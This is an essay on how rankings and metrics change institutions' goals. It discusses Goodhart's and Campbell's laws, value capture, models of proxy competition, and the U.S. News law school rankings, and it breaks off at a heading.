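# How ranking systems changed the goals of newsrooms, universities and video creators, and whether AI assistants could change what people want

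## What does it mean for an institution to take over a ranking's goal?

A ranking system is any procedure, human or automated, that orders items and so determines which get attention, money or students. Search engines order web pages, social feeds order posts, magazines order universities, and citation counts order researchers by how often other researchers refer to their work. Institutions that depend on a good position change what they do to get one. Often they change only their behavior, but sometimes they also change their idea of what they are for.

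A newspaper editor whose readers increasingly arrive through a search engine might start to rewrite headlines. "The long way home" becomes "Flood families return to Carlisle after six months", because people type the name of the city into the search box. This is search engine optimization (SEO), which means shaping content so that search engines place it higher. At this stage, the stories and the editor's opinion of which ones matter haven't changed. Some years later, a reporter proposes an investigation into the county's care homes. The editor finds that few people search for the subject and turns the proposal down because the story seems weak, without feeling that anything is being sacrificed.

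The search figure is a proxy for whether the public needs the story, which is harder to measure. Governments have long relied on proxies too. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines a social indicator, in the strict sense, as a set of statistics that can stand in for something nobody can measure directly, and adds that people often use the term loosely for any data about social conditions.

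### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known warning about proxies comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to help control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. *The Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (Hartmann, Huang and Schoenmaker, 2018) recounts that Charles Goodhart of the Bank of England and a colleague had found quite a stable relationship in Britain in 1970. A later Bank paper concluded that equations describing such relationships were accurate enough to guide policy. In 1971 the authorities changed the way they managed money and credit, and Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, found that broad money then grew faster than the equations predicted. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience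 of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy".

By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, in Britain and elsewhere. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a repost of Goodhart's own recollections, notes that the oil shock and the wild interest rates of 1973–74 would explain some of the damage. Remarkably, the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any regular pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse" once the authorities try to use it for control. The remark was offhand and based on limited observation, and Goodhart never expected anyone to use it seriously.

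Two examples show how a statistic can stop being reliable. *Financial Innovations and Monetary Policy* (Moses, 1983) describes how American banks distorted M1, a narrow measure of the money that people have ready to spend. Banks opened nominal branches offshore, which kept some balances out of their reports to the Federal Reserve even though the money was available at home every day. They also devised accounts that made funds available during working hours but left them out of the count at the end of the day. As a result, the reported money supply diverged from the real one. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives a simpler, hypothetical example, in which sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later and a government restricts those sales to slow population growth. Couples would then marry without rings or have children without marrying, so the correlation, though real,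 would break down once the government tried to use it.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law came later, from anthropology. In *'Improving ratings'*, Strathern (1997) studied the spread of audit through British universities and argued that audit put at risk the very thing it audited. The paper contains the sentence "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which Strathern wrote about examination results, according to FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*. This claim is much wider than Goodhart's, which concerned statistical relationships that a government tries to exploit. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) observe that wider use has made the term ambiguous, and that Campbell's law arguably came first. The safest general version, which keeps Goodhart's hedge, is that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being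 a good measure.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to tell whether social programmes work, argued in the 1970s that the more officials rely on a number for their decisions, the more pressure they create to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. The claim about distorting the activity goes beyond Goodhart. In one American experiment, contractors who were paid according to gains in pupils' test scores taught the answers to questions on the final test. This ruined the test as a measure and some of the teaching as well. The contractors replied that higher scores on that test were exactly what they had agreed to deliver. Campbell's grimmest example was the body count in Vietnam. The American military introduced it as a more cautious replacement for inflated casualty estimates, then began to judge battalions by it. Campbell believed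 that having bodies to count became a new military goal, which replaced or joined older ones such as holding territory.

Campbell made a stronger claim with that example than either law needs. A measure can fail completely without anyone's goals changing. The American banks that hid balances from the statistics were still pursuing ordinary profit. An organization might also adopt a measure as its purpose while the measure stays fairly accurate. Evidence that people have gamed a ranking therefore doesn't by itself show that the ranking has changed their goals.

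### Adaptation, selection and internalization

Suppose that ten years after search engines arrive, a country's newspapers carry many more stories on subjects people often search for and far fewer investigations. An outsider with a complete archive could measure the shift exactly and still not know which of three different things had happened.

This could be adaptation, meaning the editors changed their behaviour to rank higher but kept their own goals. In that case, they still think the care-home investigation is the best thing a paper can do, and they run the searchable stories to pay for it.

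Selection could explain a change in what newspapers cover, if those that happened to suit the ranking survived and the others closed. Suppose a country starts with 100 newspapers, half covering celebrities and half covering local government. If 40 of the celebrity papers and only 10 of the others survive the decade, the celebrity share rises from 50 to 80 per cent without any surviving editor changing their opinions.

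Or it could be internalization, in which editors come to treat the ranking system's objective as their own. These editors would turn down the care-home story even in a week when traffic didn't matter to the paper, because they now think a story few people look for isn't very newsworthy.

The categories mix in practice, and which one applies can depend on whose goals are in question. A newsroom might promote the reporters with the best traffic figures while reporters with other ideas leave. After ten years the staff may sincerely believe that popular stories are the good ones, but they all believed it when they arrived, so the change among individuals came from selection. The newsroom as a whole now applies a standard it did not apply before, and it makes sense to call that internalization at the level of the newsroom. Claims about "journalism" or "the universities" need the same care, since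 a whole field can change because some organizations close and others are founded.

### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has a name for a strong form of internalization. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, sets three conditions:

1. An agent has values that are rich, subtle or only half-formed, or is still developing them.
2. The agent is immersed in some larger setting, often an institution, that presents an explicit version of a value, typically a simplified, standardized or quantified one.
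3. That explicit version, unmodified, comes to dominate the agent's reasoning in the relevant domain.

Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes an interview in which Nguyen describes the last step more bluntly: "the simplified version takes over."

The conditions exclude more than they first seem to. A website whose founders only ever wanted clicks had no richer values to capture. Nguyen also excludes people who adapt an outside value to their own circumstances, which is how most people get most of their values. To "dominate", a value must be the main source of reasons for what the agent does, so a newsroom that treats search traffic as one goal among several has internalized it without being captured. Consent makes no difference. Someone who buys a fitness tracker hoping that its step count will take over is captured if it does. Nor does the agent need to have had settled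 values beforehand. A trainee reporter who learns what a story is from the traffic dashboard, before forming any view of their own, has taken what Nguyen calls a shortcut, which also counts as value capture.

The most important case that does not count as capture is a proxy kept under what Nguyen calls "full reflective control". Nguyen gives the example of a person who wants to be healthy in a broad sense that is hard to put into words: comfortable in the body, less clumsy, able to do difficult physical things. The person aims at a step count because it is an easier target. After a few months the person asks whether all this walking has helped, and then keeps the target, changes it or drops it. The person still judges the target by the richer value. An editor could treat search figures in the same way, looking at them every morning and asking once a year whether the paper has got any better.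 A captured editor may behave the same way from day to day, but either skips this review or holds one that cannot change anything. The line is easy to cross. Nguyen observes that many cases of capture begin as innocent proxies, as when people put on a tracker for their health and find years later that they have forgotten about their health.

Groups can undergo value capture as well as individuals. Nguyen mentions philosophy departments that come to care about their university's student evaluation scores. Other groups agree that they value something vague, such as curiosity, and then decide everything by whatever clear number is available. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry gives a larger example, the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee that issued the index said in a long accompanying report that the ranking was a gross oversimplification.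 Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to climb the ranking, although a higher place brought no concrete reward. Nguyen also extends the idea to communities too loosely organized to count as agents, as long as they can still be said to have values.

Value capture isn't bad in every case. Nguyen thinks it has real costs, mainly because standard values fit particular people and groups poorly, but he treats it as a trade-off.

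### What counts as an institution's objective

Nguyen allows that law schools which changed their work to suit a published ranking may have been responding to incentives without changing their values. Nguyen lists newspapers that chase clicks over their own sense of newsworthiness as an example of value capture, but only in half a sentence and without naming a newsroom. Settling such a case requires knowing the institution's objective before and after it began responding to the metric. Because an institution has no mind, its "objective" can only mean the standards that guide the decisions of the people who work there, and the evidence of those standards varies greatly in quality.

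Mission statements are the easiest evidence to find on whether an institution has taken over a ranking's goal, but also the weakest. This is because of what Nguyen calls application capture, in which an agent keeps describing a value in the old words but uses the metric to decide whether a given piece of work lives up to it. An academic may say for a whole career that the point is truth and understanding, yet judge each article by its citations and the rank of the journal, and then write more articles like the ones that did well. A newspaper could likewise promise to "serve the public" for thirty years, even as it came to judge that service by page views.

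Budgets are harder to fake, because money spent on one thing is not available for another. If a newspaper's investigations desk shrinks every year while its audience team grows, its priorities have shifted in practice. But a budget cannot separate adaptation from internalization, since a paper may hire search specialists to keep its investigators employed. Criteria for hiring and promotion come closer to separating the two, because they show what the institution rewards in its own people when it has some freedom to choose. They also determine who will set the standards in ten years. Even so, managers can promote people for bringing in traffic because the paper needs the money.

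The most direct evidence is what insiders call good work in private, such as which pieces colleagues admire, what an editor praises in a meeting, and what counts as an embarrassment. The editor in the opening example revealed the change by calling the care-home story weak. If the editor had said "We can't afford it", that would have pointed to adaptation. This kind of evidence is also the least likely to survive. Few researchers observed newsrooms and faculty meetings before the rankings arrived, and people who remember that time may make it sound better than it was.

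### The removal test

The removal test is a more active way to tell adaptation from internalization. It checks whether behaviour returns to its earlier state after the ranking reward has gone. Editors who chose searchable stories only for the traffic should go back to their old choices once traffic no longer benefits them, while editors who have come to believe that those are the better stories should carry on choosing them.

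The comparison should remove the reward but keep the score visible. If the score disappeared too, an editor who cares about search figures for their own sake could no longer pursue them, and might look just like an editor who never cared. The comparison also has to follow the same organizations, and preferably the same people. In the example of the 100 newspapers, the surviving celebrity papers would keep printing celebrity news after the reward disappeared because they had always liked it.

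The Human Development Index comes close to an accidental removal test, because governments could see their scores but no money depended on them. Their enthusiasm seems to show that they wanted a high score for its own sake. But a good reputation is also a reward, and a minister whose country falls in a well-known ranking may face bad headlines and a pleased opposition.

This difficulty is general, because removing one reward may leave others in place. When a search engine stops sending readers to a news site, advertisers may still pay by the page view, the owner may still tie bonuses to traffic, and reporters may still want high traffic figures for their next job application. The old behaviour can then continue even if the newsroom's goals never changed.

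Habits can also outlast a reward even if nobody has come to value what they produce. The paper's publishing software still requires a search headline for every story, and younger reporters have never written any other kind. The paper closed its investigations desk six years ago and no longer has the money or people to rebuild it, even if the editor wants it back.

Both problems make behaviour persist even where goals have stayed the same, so persistence alone is rather weak evidence of internalization, while a prompt return to the old ways is good evidence of adaptation. Persistence is stronger evidence when it appears in new decisions that no routine covers, such as launching a section or choosing an editor, and in decisions where keeping to the ranking's standard puts the institution at a disadvantage. For example, suppose the editor had a staffed investigations desk again, in a year when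 traffic earned the paper nothing, and the reporter proposed the care-home story again. If the editor still called it a weak story, the editor's goals would probably have changed.

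## How can a measure turn into a goal?

Search traffic can become a newsroom's goal even though few editors decide to value it for its own sake. This kind of change can happen when organizations are rewarded for scoring well, when those that suited the measure from the start grow, when others imitate the top scorers, or when jobs, software and training are built around the measure. These mechanisms often work together, but some can transform a whole field without changing what anyone in it wants.

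### Reward

When a search engine rewards a feature of web pages, site owners produce more of it. AltaVista, a leading search engine of the 1990s, ranked pages largely by how well their words matched the user's search. *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes, 2024) describes how site owners responded by stuffing their pages with popular search terms and adding hidden text. Matching words then became a worse guide to whether a page was useful. This was purely adaptation, since the owners wanted visitors all along and presumably never came to care about keywords.

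A newsroom's position is less clear, because the work that brings in traffic is often worth doing anyway. Suppose an outlet has 100 hours of reporting time a week. It spends q hours on work that no ranking counts, such as sitting through council meetings, and r hours on work that brings measurable traffic. Both serve its mission, but with diminishing returns, so the fiftieth hour of either adds less than the first. A simple formula with this property is:

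mission value = √q + √r, where q + r = 100

A platform now starts to reward traffic. If λ (lambda) stands for the extra weight that the outlet gives to counted work, the outlet chooses its hours to maximize:

√q + (1 + λ)√r

At the best split, moving an hour from one kind of work to the other gains nothing. One more hour of uncounted work adds about 1/(2√q), and one more hour of counted work adds about (1 + λ)/(2√r). Setting these equal gives √r/√q = 1 + λ, so r/q = (1 + λ)².

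| Extra weight on counted work (λ) | Uncounted hours | Counted hours | Mission value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 13.42 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 12.65 |

Because of the square, a modest reward shifts many hours into searchable stories. At λ = 2 the outlet has dropped four-fifths of its uncounted work, but mission value has fallen by only about 11 per cent because the searchable stories also do some good. The staff might not notice a loss of that size. The loss would be much larger if the extra hours went into tricks that helped no reader.

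While the platform pays, λ could reflect money, conviction or both. Internalization means λ stays above zero after the reward ends. An outlet that had only adapted would return to the 50/50 split. If λ instead fell from 2 to 1 and stayed there, the outlet would settle at 20/80. The remaining weight would be internalized, as long as no other reward was sustaining it.

*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) summarizes the standard advice from economists who study pay, which is that the less well a measure reflects the goal, the weaker the incentives tied to it should be. If the measure is useless, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage. This works for an employer who sets the pay, but a newspaper can't decide how strongly a search engine rewards traffic. If the newspaper ignores the reward, its rivals may outgrow it.

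### Selection

Suppose that outlets led by rankings start with 10 per cent of a country's news audience, and that the ratio of their audience to that of other outlets grows by 20 per cent a year. The ratio starts at 1 to 9, so after 10 years it is 1.2¹⁰/9, or about 0.69, which gives them a share of 41 per cent. After 20 years their share is 81 per cent, even though no outlet has changed its mind about whether to follow rankings. The result depends on the size of the advantage. If the ratio grew by 5 per cent a year instead, their share after 20 years would be only 23 per cent.

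Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, applied the same logic to research. They simulated 100 laboratories that compete to publish. One new hypothesis in ten is true. Each lab has a set chance of detecting a true effect, called its power, and puts some effort into avoiding false positives, which slows it down. For new hypotheses, journals accept every positive result and no negative ones. At each step an old lab closes, and a lab with many publications founds a new one, which inherits the founding lab's methods with small random changes. No lab cheats or changes its methods in order to publish more.

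In Smaldino and McElreath's model, carelessness spreads because careless labs publish more. For example, two labs might each detect 80 per cent of true effects and do no replications. The careful one has a false-positive rate of 5 per cent and starts a study in 62.5 per cent of time steps, while the careless one has a rate of 20 per cent and starts a study in 76.5 per cent of them. Over 1,000 steps, the careful lab publishes about 78 papers, of which 28 are false, and the careless lab publishes about 199, of which 138 are false. The careless lab also reports slightly more true findings, 61 against 50, because it runs more studies. Because it publishes more papers, its students go on to start more labs. When Smaldino and McElreath held the detection rate for true effects constant and let effort evolve, effort fell and false discoveries multiplied.

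They also tested replication as a remedy. A failed replication lowered the original lab's score by 100 times what a new finding added. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, only more slowly. Some careless labs escaped detection by luck, and these had the highest scores of all. In a published correction, Smaldino and McElreath (2023) explained that one set of runs, meant to let labs evolve a habit of replicating, contained a coding error that kept every lab replicating at the starting rate. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the simulation in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* and found a brief burst of replication that the error had hidden, but the original conclusions held.

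It is less certain how far this describes real laboratories. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average study had only a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, and this had not improved despite decades of appeals from statisticians. Selection would produce this pattern, but so would researchers knowingly choosing cheap studies. Smaldino and McElreath think both are probably involved, and acknowledge that the question can't be settled with the data.

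### When does competition limit the damage?

In their simulation, careful work never helps a lab to publish. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) changed this one feature by letting effort also improve a lab's choice of hypotheses. With minimal effort, 1 per cent of a lab's hypotheses were true, and with great effort, nearly 25 per cent were. High standards could now survive, because a lab that cut corners slightly tested more false hypotheses, still identified most of them as false, and so had less to publish.

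Effort still collapsed when every lab received the better hypotheses without working for them. Having to work for them protected good science, but only within limits. Without replication, the protection required methods good enough to reduce false positives to about 8 per cent. A field that began with very low effort stayed there, because the good and bad outcomes were both stable. Competition on a proxy is therefore less harmful where doing better work is also the easiest way to raise the score.

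Braganza's model adds people who care about the real goal. The work of each of its 100 agents can be pictured as an arrow. The arrow's length is the agent's effort, and its direction determines how much that effort adds to the proxy and how much to the goal. The angle between proxy and goal represents how good the measure is. At 0 degrees the two are identical. At 45 degrees, effort aimed only at the proxy advances the goal about 71 per cent as much as effort aimed directly at the goal. At 90 degrees it doesn't advance the goal, and at larger angles it sets the goal back. In the main version, agents choose how hard to work but inherit their direction. Those who score below a cut-off risk losing their place to a newcomer who copies a winner's direction, with small random changes.

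With a 45-degree proxy and agents who cared only about winning, the agents served the goal best over 100 rounds when about 60 per cent of them fell below the cut-off. They made little effort when competition was milder, and many gave up when it was fiercer, especially those whose methods served the goal best, regardless of talent. Braganza then made the agents care moderately about the goal and ran the model for 10,000 rounds. The best level of competition dropped to about 20 per cent of agents below the cut-off. The drift towards the proxy stopped short of the extreme, because agents whose methods did very little for the goal weren't motivated enough to work as hard as winning required.

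Braganza calls the resulting state "lock-in". Everyone values the goal and knows they contribute little to it, but competition keeps the system from changing. In a version of the model where agents could choose their own direction, they ended up roughly twice as far from pursuing only the proxy.

In this model, the agents' concern for the goal is a fixed number, so competition cannot reduce it. Under lock-in, a whole field therefore acts against values its members still hold, even though they have not internalized the proxy. If newcomers did internalize it during training, adopting it as their own standard, the concern that limits the drift would weaken and the field would move closer to the proxy.

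Online creators often choose their methods deliberately, and *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models them that way. Creators compete for users on a platform that recommends whatever will get the most engagement. Each decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks such as clickbait headlines, both of which raise engagement. At a Nash equilibrium, where no creator can do better by changing strategy alone, average quality can fall when tricks become harder to use. This could happen if tricks annoy viewers, so that a creator who relies on them must also offer enough quality to keep people watching. Once the tricks become too hard to use, the creator can cut back on both.

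The platform could also end up with less engagement at equilibrium by recommending the most engaging items than by recommending for quality. Choosing the most engaging items maximizes engagement by definition when the collection is fixed, but creators respond to the rule by changing what they make.

Computer scientists study such responses under two headings. Strategic classification covers cases where people know something about the rule that will sort them and spend effort or money to change the features it uses, as the keyword stuffers did. Performative prediction is broader and covers any prediction whose use changes the thing it predicts. If engineers keep retraining a recommender on the latest behaviour, it may settle at a point where its predictions are accurate under conditions it helped to create. Those conditions may still be bad. For example, the recommender could correctly predict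 that viewers will click on clickbait because creators now make little else. Standard models of both kinds describe how people change their behaviour, but not how their goals change.

### Imitation

Copying can spread a measure's standards to organizations that never worked out what the measure rewards. Livan (2019), in *Don't follow the leader*, simulated 200 agents who repeatedly chose among 1,000 actions. Actions differed in potential payoff, and agents differed in their talent for each one, much as a researcher may be gifted in one field and mediocre in another. Agents were more likely to keep an action the higher its latest payoff. Those who switched either copied a higher-ranked agent or tried a random action.

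More copying raised the total payoff until about 90 per cent of switches were copies. But the gains went to the top agents. At high levels of copying, the bottom tenth did worse than if they had chosen at random, and the ranking became a poorer guide to ability. In one run with 90 per cent copying, the ten leaders all settled on the same action, and even the lowest-ranked agents kept returning to it whether or not it suited them. In Livan's model, an action's payoff stays the same however many agents choose it. This probably makes imitation look more effective than it is, since in a real news market the hundredth version of a popular story earns less than the first.

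Real organizations also copy one another for reasons other than a rival's success. In *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) ask why organizations in the same field grow alike even as their managers try to change them. They call this isomorphism and describe three pressures that cause it. Coercive pressure comes from governments, funders and others on whom an organization depends. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when managers who don't know what works copy others who seem to know. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members carry the same training from one employer to the next. A newspaper might appoint an audience editor because its owner insists, because a rival has one, or because everyone who studied journalism recently expects a newsroom to have one.

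These three newspapers would look identical from outside, so similarity is weak evidence of how a practice spread. *Isomorphism diffusion and decoupling* notes that many researchers mistakenly treated similarity as the cause of the spread, when the original theory made it a possible result. How a practice spread matters for goals because the editor who gave in to the owner may think the practice is a mistake, while the one with the recent journalism degree may never have considered another way to run a paper.

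### Jobs, dashboards and training

Merton (1957) gives the classic account of means turning into ends in *Social Theory and Social Structure*. He starts from a bureaucracy's need for officials to follow rules reliably. To ensure this, the bureaucracy ties their careers to obedience and encourages somewhat more devotion to duty than the work requires, as an engineer designs a bridge to bear more than its expected load. Officials then become devoted to the rules themselves instead of the organization's purpose. When a case comes up that nobody foresaw when the rules were written, they apply the rules anyway and defeat that purpose. Merton calls this displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value".

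Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he went with an American expedition on a ship flying the American flag.

Merton doubted that self-interest could fully explain such behaviour, because officials take pride in their craft and resist changes to it even when they have nothing to lose. This pride gives a reason for λ to stay high after the reward has gone, which the example of the 100 hours lacks. The career rewards come first, and the attachment forms around them. Merton's evidence is illustrative, though, and his officials won promotion largely by seniority, whereas a ranking makes people compete with each other.

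A number can become a goal in a similar way. The newspaper hires an audience editor, whose job exists only because traffic matters. It puts up a dashboard that measures a court report and a recipe in the same unit, which sociologists call commensuration. Trainees learn from the dashboard which stories did well. In *The Measure Is the Arena*, Voinea (2026) calls this process metric capture. People build a proxy into databases, displays, incentives, routines and finally professional identities, until they understand the original value through the proxy. Voinea's argument is conceptual and offers no new data, but it predicts that capture should go further where the value is vague, where people use the number to decide who gets money, and where anyone can compare the scores. Capture should be weaker where people revise the measure often, dispute it openly or let qualitative judgement overrule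 it. Keeping several rival measures should also help, though it would make it harder for a field to coordinate.

An organization can also set all this up and carry on much as before. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that many organizations adopt offices, programmes and procedures because society regards them as proper. Doing so brings legitimacy and money whether or not the work improves. The official procedures often fit the work badly, so managers keep the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers leave professionals to do their work, avoid inspecting it closely and keep goals vague. A hospital, for example, counts the patients it treats and tries to ignore its cure rates. Similarly, a newspaper could appoint an audience director and publish a digital strategy but let its reporters work exactly as before.

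Decoupling can therefore protect an institution's older goals from a measure that it officially embraces, but only if outsiders don't look too closely. Rankings bring that scrutiny. The schools in Meyer and Rowan's account could play down data on what pupils had learned, but a newspaper can't stop a search engine from ranking every story it publishes, and readers, advertisers and owners respond to the results. Staff turnover may also weaken the protection. Reporters who join after the audience director may take the digital strategy at face value because nobody has told them that management wrote it to please the owner.

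## What did published rankings do to law schools and universities?

Law schools in the United States are an unusually well-documented case of institutions that could not avoid a ranking's influence. The magazine U.S. News & World Report first ranked them in 1987 and has done so every year since 1990. Other rankings exist, but people who mention a law school's rank nearly always mean this one. By 2004 the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder had conducted 135 long interviews with deans, professors, and admissions and careers directors at more than 50 law schools. Their *Rating the Rankings* (2009) quotes a dean who said that almost everything the school did now began with the question "How will this affect our ranking?"

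*Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006) describes the formula that those deans faced. *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings* (Frye and Ryan, 2025) gives the weights in the revised formula that U.S. News used for its 2024 edition.

| What the formula counts | Earlier weight | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation among academics, lawyers and judges | 40% | 25% |
| Selectivity (entrance test scores, grades, acceptance rate) | 25% | 10% |
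| Graduates' jobs and bar exam results | 20% | 58% |
| Faculty and library resources | 15% | 7% |

Under the earlier formula, the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) counted for much more than its official weight. A 1998 study cited by Sauder and Lancaster found that the median LSAT score of a school's new students could account for 90 per cent of the differences in rank, presumably because the other factors in the formula tend to rise and fall with it. Deans who wanted a higher rank therefore knew to work on raising that median score.

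### How measurement changed the schools

Espeland and Sauder call it reactivity when people change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. Their 2007 article *Rankings and Reactivity* traces it to two mechanisms, commensuration and self-fulfilling prophecy.

Commensuration means measuring different things on one scale. The newsroom dashboard did this with the court report and the recipe, and U.S. News does it with very different law schools. It adds up each school's points and expresses the total as a percentage of the top school's. If Yale is top with 22 points and the University of Alabama gets 10.4, Alabama's score is 47.3. A school that trains lawyers for its own region then looks less than half as good as Yale, though it may have different goals.

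The single scale also makes nearly equal schools look different. Most schools' scores are close together near the middle, so a tiny change in score can move a school several places. From 1994 to 2003, U.S. News individually ranked only about the top 50 schools and sorted the rest into tiers. Sauder and Lancaster found that in an average year, 68 per cent of the individually ranked schools changed places, mostly because of differences too small to mean anything.

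Schools reorganized their spending and jobs around the rankings. Many spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on brochures for the academics who might fill in the reputation survey. Most administrators admitted that they rarely read other schools' brochures, and one dean threw them straight into the recycling. Schools also moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high test scores. Careers staff told Espeland and Sauder that they now spent much more time finding out whether each graduate had a job, and less time advising students or talking to employers. Sometimes they had to choose between telling a student to wait for a better job and telling them to take the first offer so that the school could count them as employed on the reporting date.

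Some schools went further and manipulated the figures. They put admitted students with low scores into part-time programmes that the formula left out, or asked professors to take leave in spring because U.S. News counted the faculty in autumn. One college gave new graduates a $5 sandwich voucher for donating $1, to raise the share of alumni who gave money. It seems unlikely that anyone came to value such tricks for their own sake.

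The second mechanism, self-fulfilling prophecy, can turn a meaningless difference into a real one. Suppose a school drops from the second tier to the third by chance. Strong applicants go elsewhere, employers interview fewer of its students, and by the time the next ranking is published, the school really is weaker. An administrator at a school that had fallen this way called it "a vicious cycle".

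The reputation survey could have a similar effect, if academics who know little about a distant school rate it by its last published rank. The evidence conflicts. An earlier study by Richard Schmalbeck found that a fall in rank did not lower a school's reputation score the following year. *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?*, by Stake and Alexeev, found that rankings did influence the academics and lawyers who answer the survey, as well as applicants, particularly at lower-ranked schools.

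### How much did applicants respond?

Sauder and Lancaster tested the deans' fears with admissions data from 1996 to 2003. They compared each school with itself in different years, which removes the influence of anything permanent, such as its location. Among the individually ranked schools, a rise of one place went with:

- about 19 more applications
- a rise of 0.13 percentage points in the share of applicants with LSAT scores of 160 or more
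- a rise of 0.18 points in the share of admitted students who enrolled
- a fall of 0.2 points in the share of applicants the school accepted.

These effects are small. A school that admits 1,000 people would enrol about two more of them for each place it climbed. Climbing ten places would bring nearly 190 more applications, roughly the same as the gap between the top tier and the bottom one. The method can't rule out that some schools rose because they had improved in ways that applicants noticed for themselves.

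Sauder and Lancaster also found the feedback that administrators feared. When the share of high-scoring applicants rose by one percentage point, a school's later rank improved by about half a place. Their estimates suggest that this feedback is weak. A fall of ten places would reduce the share of high scorers by 1.3 points, which would then lower the school's rank by about 0.6 of a place. This is far too little to produce a downward spiral by itself, although the calculation leaves out employers, donors and the reputation survey.

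More recent data cast doubt on whether applicants notice small changes in rank. Frye and Ryan made their own ranking of law schools for 2014 to 2023, based on the grades and LSAT scores of the students who enrolled. They found that schools that rose in U.S. News mostly didn't attract a better-qualified class the next year. For changes in rank between 2014 and 2021, the yearly correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Frye and Ryan conclude that applicants have stopped caring about the list and that schools can safely ignore it.

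That goes too far, because a change in rank may take longer than a year to affect who enrols. Bloomberg Government's *U.S. News Law School Rankings Aren't Useful Anymore to Applicants* raises this possibility, and Frye and Ryan accept it. A school that falls may also spend more on scholarships to keep its median LSAT score up. Its new class would then look as strong as the last one, even though applicants had reacted to the fall and the school had paid to win them back.

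### Why schools couldn't keep the ranking at arm's length

Law schools could not protect their work from the rankings by decoupling, as Meyer and Rowan's organizations did, because the people they depended on read the rankings directly. A dean might think the method worthless, but applicants, employers and the university's own administrators still used the results. "For your own survival, you have to respond to the rankings," one administrator told Espeland and Sauder. Universities used the rankings to set budgets and to reward or dismiss administrators. Because one school can rise only if another falls, a school that did nothing while its rivals spent money to improve their numbers would drop in the rankings.

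Another article from 2009, Sauder and Espeland's *The Discipline of Rankings*, argues that some of the pressure came from inside the schools, because administrators began to police themselves. They did so partly from anxiety about the next list and partly because trying to outwit the formula drew them further into it. If this is right, some of the people who most resented the ranking may have helped to bring its pressure into the schools.

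### Whose goals changed?

Nguyen draws on this research but leaves open whether the administrators did more than adapt to the rankings. He thinks the applicants are a clearer case of value capture. Without a ranking, applicants had to work out what they wanted from a law school. Many now start out aiming to get into the "best" one, and let U.S. News define "best".

Much of what administrators said supports Nguyen's caution. They complained that the money for brochures should have gone to new programmes or lower tuition, and someone who had adopted the ranking's goal would have no reason to complain. The careers adviser who feels torn about recommending the first job offer still knows what good advice would be. A former dean quoted in Tipping the Scales' *Future of Law Schools* admitted that schools talk about judging the whole applicant but watch their median LSAT score because it affects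 their rank. Even one of the few deans who liked the rankings told the interviewers, "Our job and our career goals haven't changed, but now we have metrics."

But these are people describing their own motives, and deans have good reason to say they were reluctant. A school can also adopt a new standard by replacing staff and training the newcomers, even if nobody who remembers the old standard gives it up. Careers officers who failed to improve the employment figures risked losing their jobs, and their replacements would learn to see the work as counting graduates.

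There is stronger evidence from France that universities adopted rank as an aim. *Prestige Matters* (Tandilashvili, Tandilashvili and Tabatadze, 2025) reports 25 interviews at three French universities. One ranked in the world's top 50, another between 50th and 100th, and the third very low or not at all. More than 40 per cent of the interviewees, all from the two well-placed universities, said their university's main objective was to do better in international rankings. The government had set a similar target. Valérie Pécresse, the minister for higher education, wanted ten French universities in the top hundred of the Shanghai ranking, an annual world list that began in 2003. Mergers followed, partly to make French universities more visible abroad.

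Still, the interviewees were describing their university's strategy, which may not match their own idea of a good university. Most regretted the changes, and one academic complained that nobody cared any longer what people taught. The president of the top university said that the real aim was better research and teaching, and that the ranking was useful if it helped to show this. All but four of the 25 interviewees held management posts, so the interviews provide little evidence of whether ordinary lecturers had changed their minds.

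Espeland and Sauder quote a second-year law student who said that a prestigious school helps at every stage of a career. Asked what "prestigious" meant, the student answered, "U.S. News & World Report. It's the only way to go." The answer fits Nguyen's description almost perfectly, but someone who believes that employers look at rank has a practical reason to look at it too, and might stop caring about it as soon as employers did.

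Many applicants probably absorbed a rough hierarchy of law schools, much of which may be older than the published rankings, and fewer probably came to value each exact rank. Credit Slips' *Law School Rankings* (2022) quotes the abstract of a study covering every law school application from 1989 to 2017. Applicants strongly preferred Yale, Stanford and Harvard, and to a lesser extent the other schools in the top 20. Below the very top, the data could not rule out that applicants liked neighbouring schools equally well. Frye and Ryan's earlier work found that schools with a religious or ideological identity attracted better-qualified students than their rank would predict, so some applicants had other priorities.

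### What outsiders gained

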